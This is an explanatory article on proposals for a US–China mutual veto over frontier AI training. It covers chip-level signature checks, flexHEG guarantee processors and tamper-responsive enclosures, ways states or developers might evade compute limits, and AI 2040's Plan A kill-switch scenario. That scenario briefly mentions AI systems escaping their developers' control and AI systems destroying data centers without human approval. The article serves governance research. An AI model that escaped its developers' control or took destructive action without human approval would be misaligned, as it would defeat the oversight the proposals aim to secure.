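# A mutual US–China veto over frontier AI training

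## What it means for rivals to hold keys to each other's AI training

A mutual veto over frontier AI training is a proposed arrangement in which neither the United States nor China could start a frontier training run without the other's consent. A frontier training run is the large computation that produces a new AI model at least as capable as any so far. The check for consent would be built into the chips that do the computing.

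Suppose an American company has filled a data center with AI chips and wants to train its next model. It sends a description of the planned training run to one office in Washington and another in Beijing. Washington approves within a day, but the run cannot start until Beijing approves too, even if the company and the White House want it to. A Chinese company planning a run of the same size must likewise wait for Washington's approval.

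The US and China have no veto over each other's frontier AI training, and their 2026 talks on AI did not create one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware. It rated shared control of training runs "speculative", the lowest class of readiness, and found no prototype.

The two countries would also enter the arrangement from unequal positions. The United States leads in models. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and in late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. The American lead in chips is far larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce about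 one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Training runs and the chips they need

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers. To set those numbers, a training program feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. The program repeats this over trillions of words, and later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The file is finished when training ends. Using the model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per answer than training it did.

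The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one H100 would need about 800 years to perform that many, and ten thousand would need about a month. Frontier training now takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Somala and Bye. The chips must exchange their results after every small step, so training speed depends heavily on how quickly they communicate, and slow links leave expensive hardware idle. Companies therefore pack the chips into one data center, or a few joined by very fast connections.

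This physical bulk makes a veto conceivable. A building full of chips draws power, gives off heat and is hard to move, while anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that supply is also highly concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

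Frontier training may not always need one huge data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models are small by frontier standards. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a subtler form of evasion. Newer methods let different kinds of chips work on the same run, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to a declared cluster and exceed a legal limit without the regulator's knowledge.

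### How two signatures unlock one run

A digital signature is a number that proves who approved a message. The signer generates two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the text of the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the holder of the private key signed that text. The check fails if even one character has changed.

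For a two-country veto, the manufacturer would build both countries' public keys into every covered chip. The company's request would state the size of the run, which chips it would use and for how long. It would also include a fresh random number from the chips, so that nobody could reuse an old approval. To approve the run, each office would sign the request with its private key. The chip would check both signatures and start work only if both were valid. Cryptographers call this a two-of-two rule. In the general version, k-of-n, any k of the n keyholders can give approval.

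*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes this sort of shared "start switch" for the riskiest runs, but calls it speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It compares the switch to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when more than one authorized person takes part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists the same mechanism among the features that a group of chip-producing states could require in advanced chips.

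Building a signature check into a chip is easier than protecting it from tampering. In one circuit design that Ansari describes, the block that checks a signature needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Ten thousand such blocks, scattered across the chip so that nobody could simply cut one out, would take up less than 1% of it. Protecting them is harder because the party being restrained owns the building that houses the chip and has engineers and tools at hand.

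A signature also shows only that Beijing approved a certain description of a run, not that the computation on the chips matches that description. The keyholder needs an independent way to check the match, and it needs to know enough about the run to decide whether to sign. Sastry and colleagues point out that some of those details would be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

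### Seeing, stopping and damaging

Writers on AI agreements often conflate three powers that one state can have over another's AI program. These powers differ in what the state can do and in whether its rival has agreed to it.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, with methods ranging from inspectors to chips that report their own activity. It detects violations but does not by itself prevent them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), part of a project that proposes placing tamper-resistant "flexHEG" processors beside AI chips, describes an agreement that relies on verification alone. Under such an agreement, nothing in the hardware would stop a forbidden training run. A state that detected one would retaliate by other means, probably by abandoning its own limits on training. Both sides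 would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden race.

Under a mutual veto, each country agrees in advance to let the other stop its frontier training runs. It does so by accepting chips with locks that it cannot open alone. Either country can then halt the other's run by withholding a signature, without resorting to hacking or missiles. A country that wants to leave the agreement has to break the locks or build new chips without them. Both take time, and the other side may notice before the work is finished.

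Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's programs. Such deterrence requires no consent. Aarne and Petrie see a mutual veto as a "less explosive" variant of MAIM, because in both cases each side knows that the other can interrupt its progress. But the two differ greatly in practice. A keyholder can reverse a refusal the next day, and both sides know who refused what. A cyberattack on a data center may be hard to trace and hard to distinguish from the start of a war.

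In practice, a veto would depend on the other two powers, inspection and retaliation. It binds only the chips that have the lock, so someone has to find the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include an authority's approval before training, and that authority need not be a foreign rival. If a country removes the locks, the only remaining response is retaliation.

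### Two purposes for the same key

The most common purpose given for a veto in the literature is to restrain a rival's bid for dominance. Aarne and Petrie reason that a country with better AI can use it to speed up further AI research, so a modest lead may grow until the country behind can no longer catch up, or even rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects this has a reason to strike early. With a veto, it could instead bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie see the veto's value as leverage and do not expect it to be used regularly.

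That leverage disadvantages the leading state, which could instead promise that its AI will not threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and otherwise continue developing it. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to strongly prefer such a promise. They also think that it would be extremely hard to verify, and that a lagging state that accepted it would have a much weaker bargaining position once unforeseen weapons appeared.

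The other purpose is to check an AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize illegitimate power within a country. A president, or the head of an AI company with allies in government, might want to train a model that is secretly loyal to them. They may already control the domestic offices meant to stop them, including the one that holds the American key. The Chinese key would then be the only one out of their reach. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that shared control makes it harder for a lone actor to take drastic steps. They also note that it could concentrate enormous power in every party that holds a veto, which in this case would include a Chinese keyholder whom Americans could not vote out.

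A veto design that restrains a rival country may fail to stop a coup there. To restrain the United States, Beijing would only have to follow its own interest, and it could learn roughly what it needed to know from the size of a training run. To stop a coup in Washington, it would have to find out who had ordered a run and why, and then decide that it preferred the existing American government to the plotters. It could learn very little about who ordered the run or why from its size, and the plotters might not need to train a new model at all.

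### Four choices in any design

Any mutual veto must specify what needs approval, who signs, what happens if a party doesn't respond, and whether the rules cover existing models.

The usual proposal is to require approval for training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A threshold is simple to write down but awkward to maintain, because better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations each year. A fixed number therefore gradually lets more capable models through. Ansari notes that a developer can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, or spending more computation when people use the model. Lowering the threshold closes some of these gaps, but smaller runs are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or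 about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, a 10-megawatt site could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in a month, so hidden sites are already a concern at that level.

Aarne and Petrie consider the simplest veto to be one over computing in general. The chips would need an operating license, a signed permission that expires, and each bloc could withhold it from much of the other's AI hardware. A veto aimed only at frontier training runs would be harder to build, but under the blunter version, a dispute about one training run could shut down the AI services that hospitals and banks use every day.

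A two-of-two scheme requires both countries to sign, so each has an absolute veto. If any four of five signatures suffice, no single country can stop a run, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto of their own for fear that the others would join forces against them. In the flexHEG proposal, states or blocs sign changes to the rules on the chips, so a new restriction has to satisfy the party least worried about risk. If each run needs every signature instead, the party most reluctant to allow it can block it. Which office holds the key within each country also matters, because a regulator under the president's orders would be enough to restrain a rival but couldn't stop a power grab by the president.

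Silence can mean a deliberate refusal, a broken link or a government in crisis, and Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open problem. Silence delays new runs if the veto covers only those, but it shuts down work already in progress if chips depend on expiring licenses. That invites hold-up, where a country uses its blocking power to extract concessions on unrelated matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers could extend the current permission while talks continue. This would not work with two countries, because a majority of two is two, and if one signature were enough, each country could extend its own permission. Alternatively, chips could keep running at small scale or on work that the parties approved earlier. Aarne and Petrie favor this idea but consider it very hard to build into early versions.

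Designers can most easily overlook the choice of whether the veto covers models that are already trained. A veto on training doesn't stop the owner of a finished model from copying it and running it on as many chips as are available. If the veto began tomorrow and covered only training, it would preserve whatever lead the United States had that day, and American companies could still use their existing models to look for better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues considered the riskiest inference jobs as well as training, and Aarne and Petrie mention a veto on large new deployments. They also raise the possibility of separate chips for research and everyday use, with the veto applying to the research chips and a fixed set of rules to the others. That would prevent a foreign government from interfering with ordinary services, but it would also let someone trying to seize power use any model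 already approved for the everyday chips.

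## A veto built into the chips: the 2025 flexHEG proposal

A three-part series from April 2025, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which could enforce a mutual veto. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the third part, by Aarne and Petrie, covers international uses.

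The idea began with David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the overview. He imagined a chip that would apply internationally agreed rules by itself, resist all tampering and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not do this. Many safety rules cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check, and no government could justify trusting untested hardware so completely. So they widened the proposal to include reports, inspections and permissions that an authority can withhold.

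A mutual veto depends on permissions of that kind. Aarne and Petrie list it fifth among seven ways to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power between states. The other six are caps on the size of training runs, caps on a country's total computing power, caps on what models can do, sharing of the leading models, a single international project, and limits on military forces. They see a weakness in capping the size of training runs, because algorithms would keep improving and the state with more chips could use more AI to improve them. A government with a veto could object to an advance that no negotiator had foreseen. Aarne and Petrie describe the veto in only a few sentences, so most details of how it would work follow from their general rules for signing and updating the chips' software.

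### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between an AI chip and everything else in the data center. In the strongest version of the design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. It can record what the chip does, sign statements about it, and block computations that break a rule in its software. The design would be open source, so that any government could examine it.

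It also encrypts all data leaving the chip and gives the key only to approved processors elsewhere. This lets it control which chips work together. A chip that cannot exchange results with thousands of others is of little use for frontier training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the high-speed traffic between H100s would take about 3% of each chip's computing power. They consider the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center, the most promising place for outside engineers to add a guarantee processor. Data centers can already replace that card with another manufacturer's.

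A sealed case, called the secure enclosure, surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor to stop the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and drilling through it changes its electrical resistance. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them working if someone disconnects the power. When any of these sensors detects an attack, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it.

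An agreement that relies on inspections may need only a seal that shows signs of tampering, but a veto needs a self-destruct mechanism that tampering sets off. A government that has decided to ignore a refusal will not mind leaving evidence. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The enclosure is the weaker of the two parts. Petrie and Aarne judge that a nation-state can probably break the best enclosures available today, though they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters for a veto because a government that wants to train a frontier model without permission would need tens of thousands of working chips, while a thief copying a finished model may need to open only one enclosure.

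### Counting one training run across many chips

To enforce a rule that applies above a compute threshold, the chips must track how much compute a training run has used so far. Each chip can measure only its own share, and adding the shares together is difficult.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, reporting a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. The processor attaches this list to any data it sends. A processor that receives the list adds any chips it had not yet recorded and, for the others, keeps the higher of the two figures. The sum of the entries is the most computation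 that could have contributed to the result. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would impose a delay before outside data could be loaded, or require an auditor to vouch for it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations this way.

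Petrie and colleagues note that a developer could still evade the veto by training several smaller models and combining them into one system. If the models exchanged little data, no guarantee processor could detect that its model was part of a larger system. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the threshold lower to account for this.

### A broad veto and a targeted one

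A country exercises the broad form of the veto by declining to renew the operating licenses on the other bloc's chips.

The license has to expire because the owner of a data center controls all the information that reaches the chips. If Beijing sent an American chip a command to stop, the owner could block it. Blocking messages can't keep a chip running if the chip stops by default when its license expires. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

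Companies already sell chips that check for licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a chip. For AI chips, the paper describes a license that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A license can also carry the identity number of a single device, so Beijing could refuse to renew the licenses of one American data center and leave the others running.

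The targeted form covers only new kinds of training runs that push the frontier and much larger deployments of existing models. It is harder to build, partly because counting operations, as described above, doesn't show whether a training method is new. To recognize a new method, a guarantee processor would need a reliable description of what all the chips are doing together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation and that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample to check the declarations. Even detecting reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a model receives rewards for good results, is on their list of tasks for future research.

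### How the rules change and expire

Guarantee processors need new software from time to time, to fix bugs and to keep the rules up to date with AI. An approver is a state or bloc whose signature is needed to change the rules. If the United States and China were the only two, an update would work as follows:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores both countries' public keys in the guarantee processor.
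2. Once the two governments agree on new rules, engineers write them into the firmware, the basic software that runs the processor. Each government signs a short digital fingerprint of the new version.
3. The processor calculates the fingerprint for itself, checks the signatures against the stored keys and counts how many different approvers have signed. It installs new rules only if all of them have.
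4. The update contains its own expiry date. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example, and suggest one month for the first versions, which are likely to have more bugs. A clock inside the device keeps track.
5. Before that date, the approvers must sign a new update or extend the current one. If they do neither, the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a short list of computations that it always allows.

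An update can also change who signs future updates. Since both countries have to sign it, neither can remove the other's key.

Aarne and Petrie included the expiry date so that owners could not ignore new rules by leaving old firmware in place. The date also means that a country that rejects an update can eventually stop the chips, unless someone else can extend the current rules. If the firmware did not expire, rejecting an update would only keep the old rules in force.

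A refusal of this kind takes time to work. If China decided to stop an American training run the day after signing a three-month update, the chips could keep working for almost three months, more than enough time for ten thousand H100s to complete a run at the European threshold. A broad veto would therefore need much shorter licenses to stop a particular run, and data centers would have to collect them more often. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them over one-way connections that carry a license in but no data out. A targeted veto avoids the delay because the chips need permission before the run begins.

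### Who can stop the chips

The number of signatures the chips need to keep running determines who can stop them. The same hardware can require signatures from both countries, which lets either one stop the chips by withholding its own, or from only one, which prevents either from stopping them alone.

| Approvers | Signatures needed to keep chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Both | Either country alone |
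| Two | Either one | Only both together |
| Three | All three | Any one alone |
| Three | Any two | Any two together |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

If *k* of *n* approvers must sign, stopping the chips takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. The first row is a mutual veto between the United States and China. Under the second row, each country could sign for its own chips. To protect against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest licenses that any one of several major states can sign, so that no state could disable another's chips on its own.

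If the European Union joined as a third approver, new rules would still need all three signatures, but a majority could extend the current ones. China would no longer have a veto over American computing, because the United States and the European Union could extend the rules without China's signature. But if China and the European Union both refused, the United States could not extend the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie warn that two approvers could use this position to make demands of the third.

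The two might not have to shut down their own chips, because their signatures would be enough for a valid extension. They could sign one and install it only in their own data centers, unless the design forced them to share it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome such pressure if it made a reluctant state share AI's benefits or accept stricter safety rules. In a US–China agreement, the third approver would have the deciding signature whenever the US and China disagreed.

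Letting any one approver extend the rules removes this danger but allows an approver to evade stricter rules. Suppose all three agree on a stricter update after discovering a new risk. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules exist.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies besides requiring more signatures. Chips could report which version of the firmware they are running, although a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Or each approver's private key could be stored in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that design to further research.

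### The case for keeping the veto

Most of these arrangements are meant to stop a single approver from shutting everything down. Aarne and Petrie also consider allowing such a veto. They argue that if advanced AI could threaten everyone's survival, requiring all the major parties to consent to its development could be justified.

The argument is stronger if a refusal stops research without stopping hospitals and banks. The baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, is meant to make this possible. It could allow any computation on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and has only a slow connection to the outside. It could also allow specific work that the approvers had permanently signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. If the approvers signed most popular models this way, many data centers could operate without a current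 license, and only developers of new models would need one.

A baseline ruleset would make the broad veto work almost like the targeted one. When a license expired, the chips would keep running approved work but block frontier training. Anything not on the approved list would be blocked by default, so the chips would not need to identify every new kind of training run.

Such a list would have to be nearly right from the start. No approver could revoke the baseline, and nobody could force owners to install a corrected version, so a loophole might last as long as the chips. An approved model might also prove dangerous years later. Who may add to the list also matters, because a state that could approve its own work could escape the agreement. Early flexHEGs would therefore probably have to do without a baseline.

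Even with a baseline, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The United States would now have the most to lose, because its companies lead in AI models.

### When one side breaks its own locks

The most serious objection in Aarne and Petrie is that a state could secretly defeat the controls on its own chips. Suppose Chinese engineers find a firmware flaw that lets them switch off the signature check on every chip in China, and Beijing keeps it secret. When the current rules are about to expire, Beijing rejects each proposed update and refuses an extension. American chips then lock down while Chinese chips keep running. The United States could do the same to China.

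Even without a shutdown, the state that had broken its locks would gain an advantage. It could refuse to sign any change to the rules and remain the only one free to ignore them, while its rival would still need permission to start a frontier run.

The size of the danger depends on how the locks fail. If engineers have to open each enclosure by hand, the state gains usable chips slowly, and inspectors or spies have time to notice. A software flaw could unlock a very large number of chips almost at once, and it might leave no broken seal for an inspector to find. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out such a flaw, and they think the mere possibility could make major states reject binding rules on chips.

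Allowing a single approver to extend the current rules would prevent the shutdown, but neither country would then have a veto, as in the second row of the table. This protection against dishonest refusals would also make honest ones ineffective. A good baseline ruleset would confine the damage to research, but that is where the cheating state would most want to get ahead.

Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement with verification alone would probably be more stable. Each side would keep chips that it could use freely, so a country that discovered cheating could respond at once. They support this view with a simple game-theory model. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue instead for blocking violations in advance. Nora Ammann, another of the flexHEG designers, and her co-author argue that AI could cause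 harm so great that punishing the violator afterwards would be pointless. The choice between these positions depends on how much damage a country could do between breaking the rules and facing a response. Aarne and Petrie consider it implausible, for now, that a few hours would be enough to do that much harm.

### Chips outside the system

A veto built into new chips would not affect the millions already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to run for years with limited or no guarantees, though engineers might add some flexHEG functions to them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, random inspections of the places that hold them, and a recall of some for refitting. Because ownership is concentrated, they expect the census to find most existing chips, but not to prove that no government has a secret data center.

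Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures in Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

A veto that covered only new chips would also favor the United States at first, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and so would hold most of the older, unrestricted chips. China would have good reason to insist that those chips be refitted or shut down before it gave the United States a veto over its own new ones.

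### The state of the technology in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the large data centers they were planning for the second half of the decade. The technology will not meet that date. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering, including the flexHEG design, in the class "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. That is one class above the rating for shared control of training runs. The flexHEG team had built a small device that measures a chip's power use, but this is far from a sealed processor that can refuse to run a computation.

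Ansari also points to two weaknesses in the design. It depends entirely on a single guarantee processor, although one processor is easier to protect than many scattered circuits. And nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they had begun in December 2026, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. They thought refitting existing hardware might take only two to four years if it proved straightforward. Petrie and colleagues hoped that AI programming tools would reduce the cost of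 the software, but factories would still need time to make new chips and companies would still need time to replace their old ones.

Commercial demand may produce some of the parts sooner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against attacks by nation-states, tells buyers of AI chips to require tamper protection and a way for chips to prove their identity and condition. It notes that designers must include these features before sending the design to the factory. Petrie and colleagues had hoped for this path, in which companies first buy secure chips to protect their models from theft and governments later adapt the technology for agreements.

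A chip secure enough for its owner may still be inadequate for a veto, because the veto restrains the owner. Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and need not be impossible to break. That may be a realistic standard for verification, but under a veto, chips that had been tampered with could already be training a model by the time an inspector found them.

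*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding a shared processor by recording digital fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. The components, such as passive splitters for optical cables, already exist, but the complete device is still a concept. A passive splitter can copy traffic but not stop it, so this approach could help a rival check what happened in a data center without giving the rival a veto.

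## A US–China deal with mutual off switches: AI 2040's Plan A

The flexHEG papers focus on hardware and leave open how two rival governments would come to use it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit research foundation, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China make a deal that lets each shut down much of the other's AI computing. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people.

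Both scenarios concern an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly design better and better successors. This would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. In Plan A, the two governments ban such an explosion shortly before it would have begun, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors give anything like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

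### From chip factories to a shared ceiling

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments would start by ordering the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander adds that buyers would need permission to resell. He notes that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to verify some customers' identities.

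The governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.

Next, the owners would move their declared chips to licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's sites to install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. The authors put its initial cost at a few billion dollars and expect it to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. Training data centers would publish their methods and a running log of their activity, while those serving customers would stay private.

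The last element is a ceiling on how capable new models may be. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they would hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would then use models at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

This ceiling is the part of Plan A closest to a mutual veto, because either government can block any increase. But this power applies to a general level of capability, so an American company planning a training run below the ceiling would answer to American regulators and would not need China's approval.

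### What each government could switch off

Alexander writes that the chips in the data centers would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States stop them at any time. A footnote adds that the technology may not be ready soon enough, and that cruder kill switches could be used until it is.

Kokotajlo describes the switch more narrowly, as covering only chips and data centers built after the deal. Each new American chip would need a code from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need one from the United States. Chips that stopped receiving codes would shut down, as with the expiring licenses in the flexHEG proposal. The switch would not cover some older computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, notes that countries would keep a reserve in "cold storage", equal to what they owned before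 the deal and outside the rival's reach.

The authors focus on new chips because they want a failed deal to leave the world no worse off than before. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centers while the two governments hold back research into better algorithms. By Davidson's reading of the plan's figures, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed with all the new chips intact, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

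Kokotajlo would therefore add a second, physical switch. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either government could then seize or destroy its rival's machines without firing missiles at the rival's territory. He would use both methods, since some politicians distrust anything that hackers might defeat and others would refuse to put their data centers abroad.

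AI 2040 calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. A government that cut off its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and Kokotajlo wants the loss to be large enough that neither government would do this over a tariff. The power to halt the chips "at any time" is therefore a last resort against something like a secret intelligence explosion. Using it to stop one training run would also stop everything else on the new chips, including services that by then would make up a large part of the economy.

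### Whether anyone would press the button

Davidson doubts that a government would use the switch even when it should. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck in return. In Plan A, the country enforcing the rules strikes first, so fear of retaliation protects the country that broke them. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its data centers and join the race.

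Joining the race might also leave China stronger relative to the United States than a fight in which each side destroyed the other's new data centers. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. After such a fight, both would fall back on their reserves, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

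A cheating government could copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place while its rival was deciding what to do. It would also have factories and robots that could rebuild the data centers, so Forethought concludes that the rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also leave people no chance to reconsider.

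Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He describes a case in which a new American president, encouraged by real progress on alignment, allows companies to start an intelligence explosion. Other governments are uneasy but think it will probably be safe, so they do not wreck their economies to stop it. He still thinks this is better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare, and because a government that expected disaster or conquest would act to stop it.

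Davidson would prefer to stop building data centers and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, there would be less spare computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also values spare chips for safety, because an AI design that people can understand and check might need ten times as much computation as one they can't.

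Davidson's objection is weaker against a veto on individual training runs. Refusing to sign one request does little harm to the refusing country and leaves the rival's hospitals and banks running, so this smaller threat is easier to believe.

### Why Beijing might agree

AI 2040's Plan A assumes that the United States makes wise choices throughout but that China follows its own interests. In this scenario, China has the same reasons as the United States to fear social disruption and loss of control over AI. Unlike the United States, it would also gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race.

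Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see it this way yet. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect their position to improve with time. They might change their minds after more incidents in which AI systems escape their developers' control, or once they conclude that the American advantage in chips will last until superintelligence arrives. Still, if he had to guess, he would say the American government would be less willing to make a deal.

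*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted soon after the scenario, questions whether China will feel that it is losing. China leads the United States in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and it may not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history just because its AI models are about eight months behind. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but the plan only works if both governments want a deal at the same time. The gap in models has been fairly steady since 2023, so each side has some reason to think it can do without an agreement.

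### The chips nobody can find

The 98.5% figure in AI 2040 is much higher than the share of chips that Epoch AI could trace to known owners. A government with access to every sales record could do better, but smuggled chips would remain a problem. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may not know where they all are, so it could be ready to make a deal but unable to prove that it was hiding nothing. He thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

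In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides a project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s beneath a hydroelectric power station, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The authors calculate that a project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because it could run far fewer experiments than the declared projects.

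Kokotajlo defends this estimate by arguing that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects, with vastly more chips, could get there in a few months. Anyone who fears the hidden project should therefore fear the current race even more. This argument supports making a deal, but it does not show that the deal would be safe, because the declared projects would obey a ceiling and the hidden one would not. The governments would have to raise the ceiling fast enough to keep the declared projects ahead of the hidden one, without being able to see its progress.

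Publishing all research makes this harder, because the hidden project could read it. Plan A therefore calls for most progress to come from more computation, which a project with few chips cannot match.

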